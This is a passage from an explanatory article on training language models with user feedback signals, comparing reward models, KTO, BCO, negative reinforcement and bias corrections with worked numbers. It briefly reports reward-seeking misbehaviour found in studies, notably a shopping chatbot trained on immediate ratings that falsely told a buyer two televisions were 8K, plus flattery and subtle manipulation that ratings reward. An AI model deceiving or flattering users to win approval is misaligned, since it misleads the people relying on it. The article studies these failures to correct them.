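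The argument is weakest for errors that appear late. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug appears after 90 days and Cursor has released a version every five hours, 432 newer versions have come out by then. Cursor's method works best when the feedback concerns the version in training, and Jackson and colleagues warn that using older data makes training harder. Even if the programmer reported the bug, Cursor couldn't easily use the report as it uses early feedback.

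Cursor has a slower measure, the keep rate, which Heule and Katz define in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to read users' next messages. It treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting in an error report as a sign of failure.

Cursor has since used the same idea, with more than 600,000 live requests, to train its Router, which chooses an AI model for each request. The Router's Compass component predicts whether the user will be satisfied. O'Keefe and Volkov, in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, report positive signals for 96% of the requests that Compass rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those it rated least likely. The gap shows that Compass does predict users' reactions. But a programmer who moves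 on without noticing a bug also counts as satisfied, so these figures don't measure how much of the code was correct.

Code can also stay in place and still have problems. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code written by humans and AI agents in 182 open-source projects over about a year. Later changes altered or removed the two kinds of code at similar overall rates, so a keep rate would have shown little difference between them. But the agents' code had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance, such as bug fixes.

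That result depends partly on how researchers decide why someone changed a line. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on other data and also found no significant difference in overall survival, but whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how they classified the changes. In their own 88 analyses, code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, whether the code outlasted human code depended on the statistical method. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, since code may last because it works or because nobody has looked at it again.

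Problems can build up across many edits without any single edit looking bad to the person who accepts it. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) studied 807 projects that adopted Cursor. According to Xia and Miller, it found that development sped up only temporarily, while the code became more complex and automated checks kept raising more warnings.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them, and reports that the share of changes that caused a bug fell over time. The paper suggests that the agents improved or that reviewers learned what to look for. But people have had less time to find bugs in recent changes, which could explain part of the decline.

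Cursor expects its agents to work for hours between messages, so users will give feedback less often, but on finished work. They could run the whole program before responding, which should expose more faults than a glance at one edit. But work with a fault that takes three months to appear would still receive a positive reward.

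## How do training methods weigh a thumbs-up against a thumbs-down?

Even if every rating were accurate, a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down would affect a model differently. Much of the difference depends on how common each label is, how the developer weights it, and whether the model still writes the kind of response that users rated.

### Training a reward model on rare reactions

The simplest way to use unpaired feedback is to train a reward model to sort responses into good and bad. The model gives each response a score s, and p = σ(s) is its estimate of the chance of a positive label. If y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, the usual penalty is binary cross-entropy:

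loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Training changes the score in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and p is the model's predicted probability of a thumbs-up. If the model gives a response a 90% chance of a thumbs-up, y − p is −0.9 when the user presses thumbs-down and +0.1 when the user presses thumbs-up. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) points out that this formula treats the two labels symmetrically unless the developer adds weights, so the more common label dominates.

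When a label is very rare, a model can get a low loss while learning almost nothing. At Meta, about 0.1% of responses got a heart. A model that predicted 0.1% for every response couldn't distinguish between any two of them, but its average loss would be about 0.008, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicted 50%. Most training steps would also include no hearts: about 88% of them, if each step used 128 randomly chosen responses.

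This is why Han and colleagues raised the share of responses with a heart to 10% in their training data. They used 100,000 responses with a heart and 900,000 without. At the natural rate of about one heart per 1,000 responses, it takes about 100 million responses to collect 100,000 hearts, so they used less than 1% of the available responses without a heart.

This changes what the scores mean. The odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001, in the live product and 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, in the training data. Upsampling multiplied the odds by about 111, so a reward model that fits the training data overstates them by the same factor:

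true odds = odds according to the reward model / 111

| Score from the reward model | True chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |

A response with a score of 0.5 has less than a 1% chance of getting a heart. Upsampling doesn't change the ranking of the responses, so it makes no difference when training only picks the best of several candidates, as Meta's did.

Average scores are less safe, because two versions of an assistant can have the same average but get hearts at different rates. If all of one version's responses score 0.5, while half of another's score 0.1 and half score 0.9, both average 0.5, but the first would get hearts on 0.9% of responses and the second on 3.8%. Meta's three versions averaged between 0.022 and 0.029. These averages are useful for comparing the versions but are far above the real rate of hearts.

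A developer can get the same change in the odds by keeping all the data and multiplying the loss on each heart by 111. Discarding data to balance the labels can make a model perform worse. In an experiment reported in *RLBFF* (2025), researchers training a reward model on yes-or-no judgements discarded examples until the two answers were equally common, which left just under half the data. The model's score fell from 83.6 to 81.5 on one benchmark and stayed at 76.3 on another. However, the original imbalance was slight, so there was little for balancing to fix.

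### Counting silence or leaving it out

Meta counted silence as negative, so its reward model estimates the chance that a response gets positive feedback. A company could instead drop the silent responses and train only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The model would then estimate the chance that a rating is positive, given that the user left one.

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 responses of each of three kinds:

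| Response | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Score with silence as negative | Score with silence left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime story | 200 | 20 | 2.0% | 91% |
| Tax answer | 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 91% |
| Risky joke | 200 | 200 | 2.0% | 50% |

If silence counts as negative, the joke scores as well as the story, because a complaint counts the same as silence. The tax answer looks four times worse than the story, though users may just be less inclined to give tax advice a thumbs-up. Leaving silence out fixes both problems, but the score is then based on less than 3% of the story and tax responses, and it falls wherever unhappy users are more likely than happy ones to press a button.

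Whether to count a lack of feedback as failure depends on the product. For a companion app, the chance that a response earns praise may be close to what the company wants to measure. But satisfied users of a tax assistant often give no feedback, so counting their silence as failure pushes the model towards responses that invite praise.

### What does a model lose without pairs?

When annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, the reward model learns from the difference between the two scores, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out. This doesn't happen when users rate single responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the model may learn which prompts tend to get praise rather than which responses deserve it.

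Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single labelled responses instead of pairs. Using Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons, they randomly kept one response from each pair, labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not, and trained a reward model with cross-entropy. They then tested how often the model picked the preferred response when given both. Its accuracy was about 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs in the standard way. The gap narrowed with more data and became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

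This result is encouraging for companies with many ratings, but the test favored unpaired data. The team chose which response to keep at random, so good and bad labels were equally likely for every prompt, and the model couldn't learn to predict the label from the prompt alone. Real users' heart reactions, however, cluster in certain kinds of chat. The annotators had also judged every response by comparing it with another, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up usually has nothing to compare it with. The loss with real user feedback is therefore probably larger than 3%.

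### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on single responses marked good or bad. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Williams and colleagues used in their experiments with simulated users. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains.

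KTO begins by measuring how training has changed the probability of a response:

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

At the start of training, r is 0 for every response. It is 0.69 for a response that has become twice as likely and negative for one that has become less likely.

The reference point, z0, is the average of r over responses that the model itself would write, and it measures how far the model has drifted overall. Because generating new responses to calculate it would be slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and use 0 if the average is negative. The reference point discourages crude changes because the model gains little from making a praised response more likely in a way that also raises z0.

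KTO then gives each response a value, which training tries to increase:

thumbs-up: v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z0))

thumbs-down: v = λ_U × σ(β(z0 − r))

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and β sets how quickly the value curve flattens. A desirable response gains value as it becomes more likely relative to the reference point, and an undesirable one as it becomes less likely.

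In KTO, responses near the reference point affect the model most because the curve is flat at both ends. The table shows how strongly a thumbs-up pushes the model, as a share of the maximum, when β is 0.1.

| r − z0 for the praised response | Push under KTO | Push under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −40 (the model has moved far away from it) | 7% | 98% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| +40 (the model already strongly favours it) | 7% | 2% |

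Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the examples the model gets most wrong. KTO gives them almost none, which helps if the feedback was a mistake, such as an accidental thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also give too little weight to examples that are hard to learn but important. The same applies to complaints. If training has already made a flattering habit much more likely, a thumbs-down on it falls on the flat part of the curve and has little effect.

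### Setting the two weights

When one label is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Suppose a company has 7,500 thumbs-up and 2,500 thumbs-down, about the ratio on Claude in late 2024. If it sets λ_D to 1, the rule puts λ_U between 2 and 3, so each thumbs-down should count two to three times as much as a thumbs-up.

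If a thumbs-up has a weight (λ) of 1, a thumbs-down has a weight of 2.5, and β is 0.1, then the push from each example at the start of training is λ × β / 4, because r and z0 are both 0. That is 0.025 for a thumbs-up and 0.0625 for a thumbs-down. With 7,500 thumbs-up and 2,500 thumbs-down, the totals are 187.5 and 156.25, a ratio of 1.2. In typed feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 15 complaints for every piece of praise. The same rule, which keeps the total for praise between 1 and 1.5 times the total for complaints, would then make each piece of praise count 15 to 22.5 times as much as a complaint.

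In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with gambles, the typical person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The training method KTO instead has a rule that gives thumbs-up feedback slightly more total weight than thumbs-down feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this rule by trial and error, and suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones. They suggest giving thumbs-down feedback more total weight when avoiding harm matters more, as in preventing toxic language.

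Results can be sensitive to these weights. In one test with equal numbers of good and bad examples, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33, still within the recommended range, lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 45.4. It made little difference on school maths problems (53.5 against 52.0).

KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains the assistant directly on pairs, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model still did better with KTO than with DPO after the team discarded 90% of the desirable examples and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. But the team discarded examples at random, whereas real users' silence isn't random, and changing the weights can't recover complaints that users never made.

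### Treating the assistant as a classifier

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, return to cross-entropy but apply it to the assistant itself. Their method (BCO) uses r, multiplied by β, as the score of a classifier that has to separate praised responses from criticised ones. They justify this with an inequality. For a good response with score a and a bad one with score b,

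−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

DPO's loss on a pair of responses is never greater than the cross-entropy loss on the two responses separately. Reducing the cross-entropy loss therefore also limits DPO's loss, even though BCO never compares two responses. To bring the two losses closer together, BCO subtracts a reference point from every score. This point is halfway between the average score for praised responses and the average for criticised ones. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) proposes calculating it differently, because an estimate from each small batch can be biased.

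The inequality assumes that praise and complaints concern the same prompts. Jung and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes well but codes badly, so it gets praise mostly for writing and complaints mostly about code. BCO corrects for this by weighting each complaint by its kind of prompt's share of the praise divided by that kind's share of the complaints. If writing makes up 80% of the praise and 30% of the complaints, a complaint about writing gets a weight of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and a complaint about code gets 0.2/0.7, or about 0.3.

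Reweighting the complaints makes it harder for the model to reduce its loss by treating everything about code as bad. But a complaint about code then counts about a ninth as much as one about writing, even though code is where this assistant most needs to improve. Jung and colleagues tried reweighting the praise instead, which worked best in one of three tests but worse than no reweighting in another.

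The tests of BCO used simulated feedback. A response counted as a thumbs-up if it had a helpfulness score of 5 in a public dataset and as a thumbs-down if it scored lower. A small model trained with plain cross-entropy beat GPT-3.5's answers 12.2% of the time. Adding the reference point and the prompt weights raised this to 16.2%. KTO failed to improve the same small model on two of the three datasets. Every response had a label, so these tests also left out responses that users don't rate.

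### Why do the two signals push differently?

A positive example identifies something the model should do more often, while a negative example identifies only something to avoid. Training on a negative example lowers the probability of that output, which necessarily raises the probability of other outputs.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out where it goes. Before writing each token, a model has a score for every candidate, and the scores determine the probabilities. Let π(y) be the probability of the token it wrote and π(v) that of some other token. After a positive reward, the scores move in proportion to

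written token: +π(y) × (1 − π(y))

every other token: −π(v) × π(y)

A negative reward reverses the effect of a positive one. It lowers the score of the token the model wrote and raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Sydney a probability of 60%, Melbourne 30% and Canberra 10%. It answers Sydney and gets a thumbs-down. This lowers Sydney's score by 0.24 and raises Melbourne's by 0.18 and Canberra's by 0.06. After a fairly large step (double these amounts), the probabilities are about 41%, 47% and 12%. Sydney is now less likely, but the most likely answer is Melbourne, which is also wrong. A thumbs-up for Canberra would have identified the right answer, but the model would have had to give that answer first.

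A thumbs-down is more useful when the model already ranks the correct answer highly. If Canberra had been its second most likely answer, the same thumbs-down would have made it the most likely. A written correction supplies the right answer regardless of how the model ranked it, which may be part of why Hancock and colleagues found corrections so much more valuable than messages from satisfied partners.

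### Learning only from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues tested the two signals separately by training a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 7,500 problems whose answers a program could check. One version learned only from its correct solutions and another only from its wrong ones. The researchers measured how often each version was right on a single try and how often at least one of 256 tries was right. The second measure shows whether the model can still find different approaches.

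| Training signal | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, equal total weight (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct solutions weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

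The model that was never rewarded for correct solutions improved its single-try accuracy about as much as the others did. It also kept the variety in its solutions, while the model trained only on successes lost some. The AIME figures are rough because the competition has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.6 points is a difference of two problems.

Learning only from mistakes eventually stops working. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of training steps, but not when they also included correct solutions at a tenth of the normal weight.

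*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on larger experiments with programming problems. The experiments started from the simplest form of GRPO, which subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If six of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 0.25 and each failure −0.75, so the successes and the failures each total 1.5 in absolute value. This automatically produces a balance similar to the one KTO's rule sets by hand. The team then gave one side more total weight than the other.

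Giving successes extra weight made the model's output less varied, because correct programs tend to resemble one another. Extra weight on failures brought quick early gains that didn't last. Failures differ so much that most of their effects cancel out, leaving mainly a general push against text that isn't code. In the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters, up to 90% of the change from training ended up in the final layer. Decugis and colleagues got better results by adjusting the balance during training. Their method reached its best accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 2,000 steps earlier in the 32-billion-parameter model.

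These findings don't directly show how to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because assistants are usually trained on a reward model's scores rather than on the ratings themselves. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers often subtract a batch's average score from each response's score before training. If four responses score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, training makes the first two less likely, even if users would have liked all four. In Meta's heart experiment, by contrast, the assistant learned only from the best of four candidate responses. That resembles training on successes alone, and the repeated farewells would fit a loss of variety, but Han and colleagues didn't measure variety.

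### Feedback on an older model

The models in these experiments learned from responses they had just written. User feedback often concerns responses from an earlier version of the model, which makes complaints riskier to train on. When a model learns from its own new mistakes, the penalties fade as it stops making them, but a fixed set of old complaints keeps penalizing the same responses. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), the negative part of the objective then pushes the model as far as possible from the old outputs and, without safeguards, eventually makes it degenerate.

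Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to weight the two signals in this situation. Each response gets the weight r − V, where r here is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and V is a number that the developer chooses. If V is 0, the model learns only from successes, and if V is 1, only from failures. For 100 old responses, 75 of them successes, the totals are:

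| V | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure | Total for successes | Total for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 37.5 | −12.5 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 18.75 | −18.75 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 7.5 | −22.5 |

Arnal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible responses, the outcome of training changes abruptly when V reaches the old model's average reward, here 0.75. If V is below that average, the trained model does at least as well as the old one and keeps a range of responses, though a very low V makes training slow. If V is at or above the average, the model typically collapses onto a single response and can end up worse than the old one. Their experiments with language models on reasoning tasks also supported choosing a V below the average.

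At the turning point, successes and failures have equal total weight. KTO also trains on a fixed set of old responses, and its rule keeps the total weight of praise at or above that of complaints. Theory and trial and error both support giving praise at least half the total weight when the feedback is old. The two methods use different formulas, though, so their agreement isn't proof.

Lowering V emphasises successes. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both show that it also amounts to adding a term that makes the model imitate all the old responses, good and bad. Some of the stability therefore comes from staying close to the old model.

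*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a later test on old maths data, in which Arnal's method averaged 48.4 and GRPO averaged 46.4. Arnal's method scored higher on four of the seven benchmarks but lower on the other three, which were all competition problems.

### Does this apply to user ratings?

Most of these experiments used maths or programming tasks, where a program can check the answer, so it is unclear whether their results apply to user ratings. Unlike a failed check, a thumbs-down may reflect one person's taste. A condolence letter can also be written well in many ways, and it isn't clear whether learning from failures would preserve that variety as it did in maths. Zhu and colleagues leave subjective tasks as an open question.

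Users also tend to report the failures that are less useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from wrong answers that are nearly right than from random ones. Users seldom report such subtle errors, so most thumbs-down will mark obvious failures, which a capable model may already have stopped producing.

But a complaint can be better evidence than praise, as it was in the BlenderBot 3 data. That supports giving each complaint more weight, while the results on old data support limiting the total weight of complaints. A reward model eases this conflict because it can learn from old complaints and then score new responses, so the assistant trains on what it currently writes. The reward model's scores become less reliable as those responses become less similar to the ones users rated, as Meta's character team found with version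 12.

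## How can developers correct for the skew?

User feedback has several faults, and correcting one can leave the others in place. For example, training on perfectly balanced positive and negative ratings will still reward flattery if users like being flattered.

| Fault | Possible correction | What the correction misses |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and unhappy users rate at different rates | Give more weight to opinions that people seldom report | Errors that users never noticed |
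| Users don't notice some errors | Have experts check unrated and praised responses | Errors that the experts also overlook |
| Users rate before they know the outcome | Ask again later, or simulate the outcome | False beliefs that nothing ever disproves |
| A thumb doesn't explain what was wrong | Learn from what users write next | Polite or mistaken messages |
| Training pursues approval too far | Cap the reward for approval, or require a minimum quality | Faults that the quality score can't detect |

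### Giving more weight to rare ratings

If a company knows how likely each response was to get a rating, it can undo uneven reporting with inverse propensity weighting. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this method to recommender systems, where people mostly watch and rate films they like. The estimate of average satisfaction is

(1/N) Σ oᵢrᵢ / pᵢ

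N is the number of responses, including unrated ones. For each response i, oᵢ is 1 if a user rated it and 0 if not, rᵢ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and pᵢ is the propensity. A rating with a propensity of 1% counts as 100 responses, because about 99 others like it went unrated.

Suppose 100,000 responses receive 750 thumbs-up and 250 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 75%. If satisfied users rate 1.25% of responses and dissatisfied users rate 0.625%, the 750 thumbs-up represent 750 / 0.0125 = 60,000 satisfied users. True satisfaction is therefore 60%.

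Schnabel and colleagues tested weighting on film ratings. They filled in every missing rating so that they could calculate the true errors, then hid 95% of the ratings in a realistic pattern. One set of predictions mistook many one-star films for five-star films and was wrong by 0.102 stars on average. Another made a milder mistake and was wrong by 0.026. Judged only on the visible ratings, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked much better. Weighting recovered the true figures.

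The method becomes unreliable when propensities are tiny. Suppose 5,000 responses each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rated. There is a 61% chance that none is rated, and they then add nothing to the estimate. If one gets a thumbs-up, it counts as 10,000 satisfied users, twice the number of responses. Schnabel and colleagues show that deliberately overestimating the smallest propensities can help, since this may reduce random error by more than it increases bias. But if some users never rate anything, their propensity is zero and no weight can recover their opinions.

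### Estimating the propensities

The company also has to know the propensities, which depend on what silent users thought. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still calls setting them a major challenge.

One solution is to survey randomly chosen users. If the survey finds that 60% are satisfied, Bayes' rule gives the propensity for satisfied users:

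P(rates | satisfied) = P(satisfied | rates) × P(rates) / P(satisfied) = 0.75 × 0.01 / 0.60 = 1.25%

The survey measured overall satisfaction, and the company can use its much larger stock of ratings to study satisfaction in more detail. Each thumbs-up counts as 80 responses and each thumbs-down as 160. If coding questions receive 100 of each, the corrected approval rate for coding is 33%, compared with a raw rate of 50%. This assumes that programmers have the same rating habits as everyone else.

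A fairly small random sample can be enough to correct the skew. Schnabel and colleagues used about 2,700 ratings of randomly chosen songs to correct for bias in more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had picked themselves. The average squared error of their predictions fell from 1.89 to 0.99. But *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes unbiased ratings as costly and scarce. A survey that most users ignore would also have the bias it was meant to correct.

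Without a survey, a company might assume that only the topic affects whether people rate. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, show what happens when that assumption is wrong. They took about 10,000 responses that GPT-4 had graded, counted those scoring at least 7 out of 10 as good, and simulated users who were more likely to rate bad responses. The table gives each method's error, in percentage points, in estimating the share of good responses.

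| How much more likely unhappy users were to rate | Raw ratings | Weighted by topic | With assumptions about rating habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting by topic was almost exact when only the topic affected whether users rated, but it failed when unhappy users were more likely to rate. The last column shows Morandi and Viswanathan's own method, which assumes that unhappy users are roughly 2.5 times as likely to rate as happy ones. It did well when that was approximately true, but did worse than the raw ratings when it wasn't.

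A company's feedback data show how many users gave a thumbs-down, but not how many unhappy users gave no feedback. Some argue that a company can use these data to calculate how often unhappy users give feedback compared with satisfied ones, but that calculation also requires the number of unhappy users who stayed silent.

Even a perfect correction would recover only what users felt, not whether the answers were right.

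### Deciding what silence means

Propensities also matter when a company trains a reward model on signals that only ever show approval, such as copying an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, estimate two probabilities for each response. One, y, is the chance that the user likes it. The other, t, is the chance that a user who likes it will copy it. The chance that a user liked a response they didn't copy is then

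y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose users like 80% of responses and copy only responses they like. If they copy half of the factual answers they like, there is a 67% chance that a user liked an uncopied factual answer. If they copy only 5% of the casual replies they like, the chance for an uncopied casual reply is 79%, so the lack of a copy is almost no evidence that the user disliked it. The reward model treats each uncopied response as partly liked and partly disliked, in these proportions.

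On one dataset, Wang and colleagues' reward model explained 52% of the variation in people's true preferences. A model that counted silence as dislike explained 15%. A model that used ordinary propensity weighting also explained 15%, because it still treated silent responses as negative. On another dataset, ordinary weighting explained 6%, compared with 12% for no correction.

The experiments used simulated copying, so it's unclear how well the method works on real users. The data show only how often people copy a response, which is the share of users who like it (y) times the share of those users who copy it (t). A 10% copy rate could mean that everyone likes the response and 10% copy it, or that 20% like it and half of those copy it. The method has to separate these cases by comparing similar responses. It also assumes that every copied answer is good, so it counts a false answer as a success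 if users believe it and copy it.

### Reviewing responses that drew no complaint

Developers need experts to look for errors that users missed, ideally starting with the responses that drew no complaint. In the earlier example of 100,000 responses, if experts checked 500 unrated ones chosen at random, about 100 would contain a subtle error. Developers could then estimate how common such errors are among unrated responses to within about 3.5 percentage points, provided the experts caught them all.

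Experts who review responses need what users lack, such as time to open the sources and run the code. Reviewing 500 responses at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours. That is practical for a regular check but far too slow for labelling all the training data.

Developers can review praised responses to see what a reward for praise would teach a model. If a company found that praised medical answers were no more accurate than unrated ones, it could stop rewarding thumbs-up on medical answers but keep rewarding them on stories.

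A language model can check many more responses than experts can and flag the suspicious ones for them to review. Some of the experts' sample should still come from responses the model didn't flag, because otherwise the company will never learn what the model misses. In Williams's experiments with simulated users, model judges missed subtle manipulation.

OpenAI has its own experts chat with each new model before release, in what it calls "vibe checks". These can reveal an odd tone, but the experts write their own prompts, so they may never ask the questions that get users misleading answers. Reviewing real conversations would fill that gap, but it raises a privacy problem because silent users, unlike those who click thumbs up or thumbs down, have not chosen to send the company a reaction.

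### Turning complaints into tests

A complaint can be useful even if the company never trains on it, because it identifies a question that the model got wrong. The company can put that question to later models and check the answers independently, instead of relying on users' approval to judge whether they are right.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The second figure is smaller because a response contains an error if even one of its claims is false. For example, if a response makes 30 independent claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, there is a 79% chance of at least one error. Cutting the 5% by a third lowers that to 64%, a reduction of just under a fifth.

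OpenAI reported a similar test for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model. According to Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult conversations flagged for factual errors, and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance.

These are real improvements on questions that had caused trouble, but a test set built from complaints contains only errors that somebody noticed and reported. A model could improve on all of them and still make as many subtle errors as before. The prompts will also come disproportionately from people who check answers.

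Such a test can also favour the newer model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated. On a test made only of questions the old model got wrong, the old model fails every question if it repeats its mistakes, while the new one fails about 10%. The new model appears far better, although the two are equally accurate. OpenAI's figures would overstate progress if most of the complaints concerned the older model. Adding randomly chosen prompts would reduce the problem, and adding errors that experts found in responses users praised or didn't rate would cover some of the errors users miss.

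### Asking again when the outcome is known

Users who rate a chat when it ends are often predicting how well the advice will turn out. For example, someone who approves of shopping advice expects to like the product, so a chatbot can get a higher rating by raising that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive in *RLHS* by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they gave a rating.

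In the main experiment, a shopper chose among three products whose details only the chatbot could see. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have been suitable. A language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings used for training.

When the shopper rated the chat immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one example, the shopper needed an 8K television, but none of the three options was 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them were. Another chatbot was trained with hindsight, meaning its evaluators had learned whether the purchase met the shopper's needs, and it said that none were.

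The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. It computes the result of the purchase without using the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't improve the result by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating.

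| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so an A/B test based on them would have missed the difference. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter, at least when the facts are clear. But while a simulation can reliably show whether a television has 8K resolution, it can't predict as reliably what will happen if someone leaves a partner or changes career. A simulation that contains the same factual errors as the chatbot would also confirm the chatbot's mistakes.

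A company could instead ask real users a week or a month later whether the advice worked. Cursor's keep rate does something similar for code without asking anyone. For conversations, the company would need to choose people at random and persuade most of them to answer, because those who reply may not be typical. Later ratings also don't help when users never learn that they were wrong, so the Claude users who kept their false beliefs might still have approved a month later.

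### Learning from follow-up messages

Users can explain what was wrong in a written complaint, but not with a thumbs-down. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages in WildChat. Users refined a request or gave feedback on the answer in 26.5% of messages, and expressed praise in 1.25%.

The team had a small Llama model rewrite its unsatisfactory responses using the user's next message, then trained the model to prefer each rewrite to the original. This turns a complaint about one response into a pair of responses to the same request, so the model learns what a better answer looks like as well as what to avoid.

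A language model judged the Llama model's responses against ChatGPT's original ones in chats left out of training. The Llama model won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. However, it reached 46.3% when the team had it write new responses without seeing the user's complaint, so the complaints account for about 6 of the 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, the complaints made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%). Users' comments appear to be most useful for learning what those particular users want.

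Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality prompts and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. With these filters, training on complaints improved the main result by 23.4 points, compared with only 2.5 without them. This supports learning from users, but it also shows that the method relies heavily on checks other than user feedback.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use follow-ups without writing new responses. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original response. The reward for a token is

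A = log(probability after seeing the follow-up / probability before)

For example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes and adds an explanation, and the user objects. With the objection in its context, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words, so training discourages them. If the probability of a word falls from 50% to 5%, its reward is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3. If the user's next message is instead about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns very little.

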